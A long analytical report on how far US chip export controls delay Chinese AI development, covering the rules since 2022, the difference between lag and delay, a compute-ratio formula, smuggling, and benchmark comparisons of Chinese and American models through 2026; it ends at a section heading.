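# How much US chip export controls delay Chinese AI, and what smuggling and weak enforcement take away

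## What the export controls restrict and what a delay means

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. Anyone sending a controlled chip to a Chinese buyer must first get a license from BIS. For most of the period, BIS has applied a "presumption of denial", meaning it refuses a license unless the applicant can show a reason for an exception. A common estimate is that the controls have delayed Chinese developers by one to three years. Whether that is right depends on how many chips reached China anyway, through smugglers or gaps in the rules, and on what counts as a delay.

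### Why AI needs these chips, and who makes them

A large AI model consists of billions of numbers, and training and running it both require vast numbers of multiplications and additions. Most of this work is done on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out thousands of these operations at once, and developers connect thousands of GPUs to train one model. The computing power involved is known as "compute". According to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper by Barath Harithas for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, GPT-4 took about 25,000 GPUs to train, the largest American training runs had reached about 100,000 by the time of writing, and a single leading model could need millions by 2030. Chips are also needed to generate every answer a model gives a user. A developer short of chips may have to train smaller models, or may train a good one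 but be unable to serve many customers with it.

Chip counts mislead because some chips do many times the work of others. Harithas projected that at the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, and added that the gap in compute was wider still because the American chips were better. Analysts therefore convert computing capacity into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) that would provide the same capacity. CSIS puts one H100 at 4 petaflops, or 4,000 trillion operations a second. China's plan for a national computing network had a target of 300 exaflops by 2025. That is 300,000 petaflops, which divided by 4 gives 75,000 H100-equivalents. This figure is rough. Chips run faster on less precise numbers, so the conversion is valid only if both figures use the same numerical precision. It also ignores memory and the links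 between chips, either of which can slow down a fast processor.

Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, designs its chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. TSMC is a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs. It depends on a few equipment suppliers, including American and Japanese firms and ASML of the Netherlands, whose lithography machines use light to print circuits onto silicon. An Nvidia chip could therefore travel from Taiwan to Shanghai without entering the United States.

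BIS reaches such sales through the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, a product from a foreign factory comes under American export law if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. If a Chinese company designs an AI chip and orders it from a Taiwanese foundry that runs American machines, the chip can fall under US rules, and the foundry then needs a BIS license before it hands the chip over. In October 2023, BIS placed this requirement on foundries working for two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Supercomputing*, 2023). A foreign firm that breaks the rule risks losing its own access to American tools, which no advanced foundry can easily do without.

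US controls may not cover a Dutch or Japanese machine with little American content, so Washington needs those governments to pass their own rules. They have reasons to hold back. The Dutch company ASML, for example, made 29% of its 2023 sales to customers in China, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*.

### The rules since 2022

The main steps were these:

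- October 2022: BIS began to require licenses for China-bound AI chips above a set performance, for goods going into Chinese supercomputers and for equipment going to advanced chip factories, as it set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022).
- October 2023: BIS changed the performance test to catch the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rule, as the trade newsletter Export Compliance Daily reported, and it extended the license requirement to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world.
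- April 2025: The government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, and of AMD's comparable MI308, according to Nellis and Freifeld, in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.
- July 2025: The government reversed course and assured Nvidia that it would license the H20 after all, Fortune (2025) reported.
- December 2025: President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to "approved customers" in China in return for a 25% surcharge, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025).
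- November 2026: BIS began to require licenses for chips going to data centers anywhere that rent significant compute to Chinese-owned companies, and for chips going to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, as the law firm's alert Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains.

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chip exports. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally withdraw most of it until November 2026. In the meantime, exporters could not be sure whether the 2023 license requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad still applied. BIS confirmed only on May 31, 2026 that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend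 to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Even a license does not guarantee delivery. By November 2026, Nvidia had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

### Finished chips and the machines that make them

Controls on finished chips and on chipmaking equipment work on different timescales, and BIS has covered them in separate rules since October 2023. A ban on chips takes effect at the next order. The Chinese buyer keeps the chips it has but cannot add the new ones its American rivals are installing.

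A ban on equipment sales doesn't stop factories from using the machines they already have. The 2022 rule covered factories making logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) at what the industry labels 16 or 14 nanometers and below, where a smaller number means a more advanced process. SMIC, China's leading foundry, nevertheless reached 7 nanometers that same year. According to CSIS, it used older lithography machines and split each fine pattern into several coarser exposures, laid one over another. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of error. A factory without better machines therefore produces fewer good chips at first, and later has trouble expanding or moving to the next generation of chips.

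Stockpiling further delays the controls' effect. When companies complained that the 2022 rule had come without warning, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that six months' notice would have given Chinese factories "substantial time to acquire key pieces" of equipment. Yet BIS left some gaps open for much longer than six months. It did not add controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips need, or on more types of chipmaking equipment until December 2024, according to a BIS rule summary.

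Analysts disagree about whether the controls become more or less effective over time. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that they could work if the decisive advances in AI come within two or three years, but that over a decade China would probably build its own chip industry, leaving the United States with lost sales and a more independent rival. Harithas expects nearly the opposite, that China can match the largest American clusters in the near term by pooling smuggled chips, chips modified for the Chinese market and domestic chips, and that this will stop working only later, when a single model requires millions of GPUs. The answer depends on whether China's output of good chips grows faster than the number needed to stay at the frontier of AI, and the equipment controls are the part of the policy that affects that output.

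### Lag and delay

People use "how far behind" China is to mean either a lag or a delay. The lag is the number of months between the best American model reaching some level of ability and a Chinese model matching it. The delay is how much later Chinese AI reaches that level than it would have without the export controls. Anyone with a fair test can measure the lag, but analysts can only estimate the delay, because nobody can observe when Chinese AI would have reached that level without the controls.

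The two can be far apart. Suppose the leading country builds a model with a certain ability in January 2025, and two countries under export controls, Northland and Southland, match it later.

| | Northland | Southland |
|---|---|---|
| Leader reaches the ability | January 2025 | January 2025 |
| Country reaches it | May 2025 | January 2027 |
| Country would have reached it without controls | January 2024 | November 2026 |
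| Lag | 4 months | 24 months |
| Delay | 16 months | 2 months |

Northland and Southland are two hypothetical countries under chip export controls. Northland has excellent engineers and plenty of money, and with free access to chips it would have beaten the leader by a year. It now looks close behind the leader, which means the controls have delayed it by more than a year. Southland looks much further behind, but almost entirely because it is short of electricity and trained staff.

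The delay equals the actual lag minus the lag there would have been without controls. For Southland, that is 24 − 22 = 2 months. For Northland, which would have been 12 months ahead, it is 4 − (−12) = 16 months. So if China would have trailed the United States anyway, the delay at a given level of ability cannot be longer than the lag. If Chinese models trail by less than a year and the controls have held those same models back by two years, then China would otherwise be more than a year ahead, unless the two figures describe different things. The two-year figure might refer to abilities that nobody has reached yet, or to how many users China can serve rather than how good its best model is.

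This reasoning treats the American dates as fixed, but the controls may move those too. American companies can buy the chips that Chinese companies cannot, which could speed up American AI and lengthen China's lag without slowing China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) evidently takes this competition for supply seriously. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which put the H200 decision into effect, requires exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order.

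### What officials said the controls were for

Three weeks before the first rule, President Biden's national security adviser described a change of doctrine in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies* (Sullivan, 2022). He said the old approach was a "sliding scale" in which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

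BIS gave narrower reasons. In its October 2022 announcement, it cited weapons of mass destruction, faster military decisions, autonomous military systems and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. A year later Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the rules kept a "clear focus on military applications", and in October 2024 Sullivan described a high fence around a small yard, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). In its 2023 rule, BIS linked the narrower military aim to the broader one of holding back Chinese AI in general. It argued that advanced chips are used to train advanced AI models, which China wants in order to surpass American military power.

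The aims shifted under President Trump. The January 2026 rule on the H200 refers to maintaining American "technological superiority" and caps shipments of a chip to China at half the number sold for use in the United States. That is much closer to the sliding scale than to the largest possible lead. According to The Express Tribune (2025), officials saw the H200 as a compromise because they feared that a complete ban would help Huawei, the Chinese company building rival AI chips. In his post announcing the decision, quoted in Xinhua's *Trump okays export of Nvidia H200 AI chips to China* (2025), Trump cited jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers. The November 2026 rule moves back towards restriction. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop buyers from getting round the existing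 restrictions "through remote computing arrangements".

Neither Sullivan's 2022 speech nor the BIS announcements of 2022 and 2023 set a target in months, so there is no official figure to judge the controls against. In *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*, the historian Chris Miller (2025) instead proposes judging them by China's ability to make its own chips, the quality of its AI models and its share of the AI infrastructure market. The first two bear directly on Sullivan's aim of a large lead. The military aim is much harder to check, because China's armed forces do not publish test scores for their systems, and commercial models are at best a stand-in for them.

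## The one-to-three-year estimate and the arithmetic behind it

The claim that export controls delay Chinese AI by one to three years appears on an AI-safety wiki, which also lists chip shortages in China and Nvidia's falling revenue there as effects of the controls. No published study appears to derive the estimate, and it can't be calculated from the other two effects. A shortage shows that Chinese developers wanted more chips than they could get, but not how many more. Nvidia's revenue in China can fall while its chips keep arriving, because a chip smuggled in through another country counts as a sale to that country.

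The range could still be right. One way to test it is to calculate how much compute the controls must have denied Chinese developers to delay them by one year or three, and then ask whether China could plausibly have obtained that much without the controls.

### Older and rival figures

Published estimates of China's lag have shrunk a great deal since 2023. That year, after the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict chipmaking equipment, industry insiders quoted in Liu's *Why Chinese AI and semiconductors could fall decades behind* warned that sanctions could leave Chinese chips and AI "decades behind". O'Callaghan's *US ban stifles China's AI progress*, an undated article written after the 2022 controls, estimated a lag of five to ten years and attributed it only partly to chips.

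By 2025 officials were describing China's lag in months. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, told Bloomberg that before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its models, people thought China was years behind, and "we realized that they are only months behind", according to Tom's Hardware's *White House crypto and AI adviser warns China catching up*. His comment is about the lag between models. The same article reports a White House view that Huawei is at most two years behind in chip design, which is a lag between chips. A range of 6 to 18 months also circulates, but it has no clear author or method, so it is unclear whether it originally meant a lag or a delay.

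In November 2026, the writer Dan Wang estimated the American lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. If the controls have also delayed the Chinese models in that comparison by one to three years, then without them China would be 3 months (12 − 9) to 30 months (36 − 6) ahead of the United States. Few people who repeat the one-to-three-year figure seem to mean that China would be ahead without the controls.

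### Turning missing compute into time

Converting a shortage of compute into a delay takes two numbers. R is the compute Chinese developers would have without the controls, divided by the compute they have with them. The other number, g, is the factor by which the compute used to train the leading models grows each year. Then:

delay in years = ln(R) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a Chinese developer would have had compute C for its next model, but the controls leave it with only C/R. If its compute grows g-fold every year, then after t years it has (C/R) × gᵗ. This reaches C when gᵗ equals R, and solving for t gives the formula.

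The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (g = 5), with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. At fivefold growth, compute doubles every 5.2 months. A developer with a third of the compute it would otherwise have (R = 3) is delayed by 0.7 years. A developer with a tenth (R = 10) is about 3.3 doublings short, which is a delay of 17 months, or 1.4 years.

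Running the formula backwards gives the compute ratio, R, that the popular estimate requires. A one-year delay requires R = 5. A three-year delay requires R = 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, which means Chinese developers would have 125 times as much compute without the controls.

The calculation so far assumes that training a model of a given ability always takes the same amount of compute, but developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less. Suppose these improvements cut the compute needed to a third each year, and that Chinese and American developers share them equally. After a year, a Chinese developer has five times the compute and needs only a third as much, so its compute goes 15 times as far. With R = 10, the delay falls to ln(10)/ln(15), or about 0.9 years. This result depends heavily on the assumed threefold improvement.

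The table shows the delay for several growth rates, including two slower ones that Epoch AI measures for chips in general. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

| Yearly growth | Delay if R = 3 | Delay if R = 10 | R needed for 1 year | R needed for 3 years |
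|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (chips sold each quarter) | 1.2 years | 2.5 years | 2.5 | 16 |
| 3.3 (world's total capacity) | 0.9 years | 1.9 years | 3.3 | 36 |
| 4 (low end for training compute) | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 4 | 64 |
| 5 (training compute) | 0.7 years | 1.4 years | 5 | 125 |
| 6 (high end for training compute) | 0.6 years | 1.3 years | 6 | 216 |
| 15 (training compute, with threefold algorithmic progress) | 0.4 years | 0.9 years | 15 | 3,375 |

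### Where the assumptions can fail

The formula treats the controls as a one-time loss, after which Chinese compute grows as fast as everyone else's. If it grows more slowly, R rises every year and the delay is longer, because the time needed to catch up depends on China's own growth rate. A developer that starts with a tenth of the compute it needs takes 2.5 years to reach the full amount if its compute grows 2.5-fold a year, against 1.4 years at the frontier's pace. Slower Chinese growth is the most plausible reason the delay would reach two years or more, and that growth depends heavily on how fast Huawei and other Chinese suppliers can expand.

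Growth at the frontier may also slow down. Part of the fivefold growth has come from longer training runs, and Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, a limit developers will reach around 2027. Training time has been growing about 1.4-fold a year. Without that factor, fivefold growth becomes about 3.6-fold, and R = 10 means a delay of 1.8 years instead of 1.4. Developers could make up for it by using more chips at once, but that has a limit too. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Anthropic and OpenAI have been growing faster than the world's chip supply by taking a larger share of it, and they can't do that indefinitely.

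Another assumption is that the largest training runs shrink in proportion to the national supply of chips. They may shrink less, because a country short of chips can give a larger share to its best developers. Suppose the largest run would have used 5% of China's compute without the controls, and that the controls cut the total tenfold. If the leading developer now gets 25% of what is left, its run shrinks only twofold, and the delay is about five months. Others, such as smaller developers or users waiting for answers, get less compute as a result. The largest runs could also shrink more than the national total suggests if many of the chips counted in it are idle. Miller cites media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may be sitting unused, many of them in data centers that state-owned firms run badly.

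Export controls could either slow or speed up China's algorithmic progress. Developers test new ideas by running experiments, so a shortage of chips could slow the search for better methods and make the delay longer than the formula gives. But a January 2025 article from the Brookings Institution, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes, argued that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use limited compute more efficiently. If that effect were strong enough, the delay could be zero or even negative. American developers can also copy any efficient methods that Chinese developers publish and apply them to far more chips, which would lengthen the lag without changing the delay.

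Finally, the formula assumes that Chinese developers are held back only by a lack of compute. If a developer is also short of good data or experienced researchers, extra chips would speed up its next model by less than the formula suggests.

### How much compute each country has

The best current estimates of national shares come from Epoch AI, which tracks AI chips through customs records, a method that works because factories in Taiwan package nearly all the advanced ones. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes itself. The American share is rising and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same data (何 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, so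 the average chip there has a little over half the computing power of the world average.

These shares put the American advantage at about seven to one. Wang gives the same ratio, while Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine to one. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Export Controls and the Future of China's AI Compute Capacity*, cites older shares of 75% for the United States and 15% for China. These come from a dataset of AI supercomputers that Pilz, Sanders and colleagues compiled for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). They estimated that the dataset covered only 10% to 20% of China's actual performance. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's data on computing clusters, also warned that the Chinese figures should be treated as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

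Customs data depend less on what Chinese companies choose to announce, but they only show where chips are, so chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia don't count toward China's share. Comparing compute across brands also means relying on the speeds that manufacturers advertise, which matters more now that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of compute by that measure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* notes that advertised speeds may differ from performance in practice.

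In the formula, R compares China with itself in a world without the controls. The seven-to-one ratio compares China with the United States, so it is a mistake to use it as R. Doing so gives 1.2 years, which is inside the popular range but is actually how long China would take to reach today's American level of compute, growing fivefold a year. China might have had much less compute than the United States even without the controls. Its six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI, and a company with less revenue usually has less to spend on chips.

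### How large R could be

World supply limits R. China has about 10% of the world's AI compute, so if the world total had stayed the same, China could have had at most ten times its actual amount, and only by buying every chip. With g = 5, the maximum delay would be 1.4 years. Even a one-year delay (R = 5) would require China to have held half of the world's AI compute without the controls, and a three-year delay (R = 125) would require more than twelve times the world total.

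Without the controls, the world's total AI compute would probably have been more or less the same in the short run. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, reports that chip production has become "a binding constraint" on the growth of AI compute. New factories take years to build, so Chinese buyers in an open market would mostly have been bidding against American ones for the same chips.

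Over a longer period, the estimate depends on which controls one assumes were never imposed. SMIC would have received its first extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest circuits, in 2019 if the Dutch government had not blocked the sale under American pressure. Miller thinks SMIC would then probably have bought many more and become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. Total supply and R could both be larger in that case, so removing only the 2022 ban on finished chips should give a lower estimate than also removing the equipment controls.

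Spending gives a rough idea of what China might have bought without the controls. American companies invest about four to five times as much as their Chinese counterparts, and Huawei's CloudMatrix system is about half as cost-efficient as what American companies can buy, according to a forum post, *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*. If Chinese companies had spent the same amount as they did, but on the chips Americans buy, the gap would have been four or five to one instead of seven to one. R would then be between 1.4 and 1.8, for a delay of about three or four months. The weak point is the assumption that spending would not have changed, since Chinese companies might well have invested more if better chips had been on sale.

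*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 report from the research firm Rhodium Group, comes closer to a comparison with and without controls. It projects two scenarios. In the looser one, President Trump makes deals with Beijing, and Chinese companies rent American compute through the big American cloud providers. In the stricter one, Washington cracks down on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licenses. For each scenario, Rhodium estimates the ratio of the American stock of compute to the compute available to Chinese firms. If the American stock is similar in both, dividing the stricter scenario's ratio by the looser one's gives a value for R.

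| Year | Gap, looser scenario | Gap, stricter scenario | Implied R | Delay with g = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 7 | 12 | 1.7 | 4 months |
| 2030, if China expands chip production successfully | 3 | 5 | 1.7 | 4 months |
| 2030, if it does not | 5 | 17 | 3.4 | 9 months |

These figures are the extra delay from strict controls compared with loose ones, so they exclude any delay the loose controls cause by themselves. They also assume that Chinese compute will still be growing at today's rate in 2030. If it were growing only 2.5-fold a year by then, the nine months in the last row would become 16. With that adjustment, a delay of a year or more is plausible for the end of the decade if China's own chip production falls short of expectations.

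The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much smuggling shortens the delay. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up around a third of China's total compute. Without them, China would have two-thirds as much compute and R would be 1.5 times as large, which would add about three months to the delay, whatever the starting value of R. This assumes that developers use smuggled chips for the same purposes as their other chips.

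These figures all concern training new models. For serving users, the growth rate of total capacity, 3.3-fold a year, is more relevant. At that rate, an R of 3.4 delays Chinese companies' ability to handle a given amount of demand by about a year, compared with nine months for training. People who say the controls have set China back a year may mean this delay.

### Studies of developers and firms

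Instead of using the formula, a statistical study could in principle compare developers under the controls with similar developers outside them. But similar developers outside them are hard to find, because the controls apply to every Chinese developer at once.

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compares the activity of Chinese and American developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It counts "forks", the copies that programmers make of a project so that they can modify it. Around major US policy events, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project for language-model projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The difference, 0.131, is the paper's estimate of the extra Chinese response, which was largest around export controls that directly restricted advanced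 compute. The paper also finds that after 2022 Chinese research shifted towards techniques that save compute, such as compressing models and running them more efficiently.

Subtracting the American increase removes anything that affected both countries equally, such as a worldwide surge of interest in language models. Causes specific to China remain, including the Chinese government's growing support for open-source AI, which the paper documents, so Jin and colleagues describe an association. Forks measure what developers are working with, and no one can convert them into months of delay. The shift in research is more relevant to the formula because it suggests that Chinese developers have been making up for part of the missing compute.

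Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, studied a single firm, the large Chinese internet company Tencent, which powered its Hunyuan-Large model with Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that was still legal to export at the time. They argued that efficiency gains like Tencent's have eroded the advantage the controls were meant to give the United States. The case shows that a Chinese company could run a large model on permitted chips, but estimating the delay would also require knowing what Tencent would have built with better ones. A 2024 CSIS study of thirty firms, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* also cites, found no negative effect on innovation, but that measure is too broad to show when Chinese AI reaches a given ability.

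Miller's own conclusion in July 2025 was that the controls "have not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese model quality", mainly because Chinese models scored close to American ones on standard tests. But a short lag behind American models implies a short delay from the controls only if Chinese developers would not have been well ahead without the controls.

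## How far Chinese models trail American ones

Most measurements made in 2026 put the lag at four to nine months. The most detailed come from the US government's AI testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department, as is BIS. CAISI (2026) reported on May 1 that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released a week earlier, was about eight months behind the best American models. V4 Pro is an open-weight model, meaning DeepSeek published the billions of numbers that make it up, so anyone with enough chips can run it.

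### How CAISI measured eight months

CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) in five fields. It ran the model on Nvidia chips in the cloud with the settings DeepSeek recommends. To rule out mistakes in its own setup, it also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one benchmark, GPQA-Diamond. These are some of its results:

| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
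|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in real programs) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience (olympiad and PhD-level problems) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
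| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles with an unstated rule) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| All five | Combined score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

V4 Pro beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on every mathematics test but was far behind it on hacking, PortBench and the puzzles. Its overall position therefore depends on how one combines the results. A simple average would count a percentage point on an easy test the same as one on a hard test.

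CAISI instead used a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams where neither the students' ability nor the difficulty of the questions is known beforehand. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

If ability equals difficulty, p is one half. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that together best fit all the recorded successes and failures. Tasks that only strong models solve get high difficulties, and models that solve many such tasks get high abilities. CAISI weighted the five fields equally, and the benchmarks within each field equally.

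On CAISI's scale, a model with a 400-point lead has ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 is 460 points above V4 Pro, so its odds are about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has a predicted 93% chance.

To turn scores into months, CAISI fitted the same kind of model to 35 AI models and 16 benchmarks, including older ones. It plotted the scores against release dates and drew a straight trend line through the leading models of each country. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, roughly eight months. Comparing V4 Pro with its nearest American equivalent gives almost the same lag, since it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight and a half months earlier.

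Random error adds little to the uncertainty, much less than the choice of benchmarks. CAISI gives V4 Pro's score a margin of 28 points either way. American models gained about 460 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or 54 a month, so the margin equals about two weeks of progress.

### Objections to the CAISI figure

Critics have objected that CAISI did not disclose all its benchmarks. Outsiders can't rerun PortBench, which CAISI built itself, or the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used. V4 Pro trailed most on these two tests and the hacking challenges. Under CAISI's weighting, the three would make up half of a score based on the nine benchmarks alone.

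But there is a good reason to keep some tests private. Questions in public benchmarks can end up in training data, and a model may then score well because it has seen the answers. CAISI also says it committed to its benchmarks in advance instead of picking them by their results. That rules out one kind of bias, but an agency could still choose fields in which it expects Chinese models to be weak.

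The other complaint, about CAISI's choice of comparison models, applies mainly to cost. CAISI compared V4 Pro's running costs only with those of GPT-5.4 mini, the one American model left after it excluded those that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per unit of text. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. A different filter could change that result but not the estimated lag, which is based on all 35 models.

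The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a better check because it is independent. It also uses item response theory to put many benchmarks on one scale, with GPT-5 set at 150. Epoch AI gives V4 Pro 149.2, just below GPT-5, which agrees with CAISI. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model released the same week, scores slightly higher at 151.0, between the scores of American models released five and six and a half months earlier. So in April 2026 V4 Pro was more than eight months behind on this index, while China's best model was about six months behind. The margins of error of the two Chinese scores overlap, but the choice of model changes the estimated lag by two months or more.

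### Why other estimates differ

DeepSeek estimates in its technical report that V4 trails the best models by "approximately 3 to 6 months", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). The technical report relies on benchmarks that DeepSeek selected. CAISI found that, on those results, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models only two months old, a smaller gap than DeepSeek estimated.

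The estimate of about seven months that circulated at the same time is an average from Epoch AI, which found at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023. A single model that is eight months behind is consistent with this.

The Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field, reports a gap of 2.7% on public leaderboards. This is a difference in scores, which can't be compared with a gap in months without knowing how fast scores are rising. Score differences also shrink when every model is close to full marks. On GPQA-Diamond, V4 Pro is one percentage point behind Opus 4.6, yet across all of CAISI's tests Opus 4.6 has about three times the odds of solving a given task.

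### From DeepSeek V4 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

CAISI's next full evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), found a shorter lag. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, was about as capable as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. In cybersecurity, it most closely matched Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. Some of the improvement may come from changes to the tests. The July results include a new hacking benchmark and leave out ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's weakest tests.

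A week later, on July 16, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). In *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, Shen (2026) reported that analysts had told the South China Morning Post the model could narrow the gap to "weeks". Whether it narrowed the gap that much depends on the index. The pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026) calculated the lag on two indexes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*.

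On the Intelligence Index, a popular ranking from a private testing firm, K3 scored between two American models that were 37 and 49 days old, a lag of less than two months. On the ECI, it scored between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. That estimate used a preliminary score, but the score of 157.3 that Epoch AI later published puts K3 between the same two models.

scaling01 explains the difference by what the indexes contain. Tasks for AI agents and short coding problems made up 58% of the Intelligence Index, and K3 is strong at coding. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. The Intelligence Index is closer to a measure of everyday usefulness, and the ECI to one of general ability.

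K3 was weaker still at hacking. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested it on a benchmark of 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code. The leading American models managed it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated break-in to a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. CAISI and UK AISI did not publish an overall lag for K3.

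Moonshot improved K3 with further training and released the result as Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. At launch it scored higher on the Intelligence Index than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026). By early December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on that index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The same article reports that K3.1 Pro reached the level of one American model within 93 days, but on a different ranking, the Progress Index.

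The best recent evidence on K3.1 Pro covers only hacking. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that K3.1 Pro did about as well on three simulated networks as Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, which puts it about four months behind. In July, the institute estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It thinks the gap has broadly held since.

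| Chinese model | Source and measure | Comparable American level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI, five fields | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8 months |
| Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | Epoch AI, ECI | October to November 2025 | 5 to 6.5 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI, four fields | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Epoch AI, ECI | February to March 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
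| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | UK AISI, hacking only | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | 4 months |

Based on the table, the lag appears to have shortened during 2026, but the amount is unclear because the rows use different measures. Only the two ECI rows use the same scale, and their lags differ by about a month.

### Turning a gap in points into months

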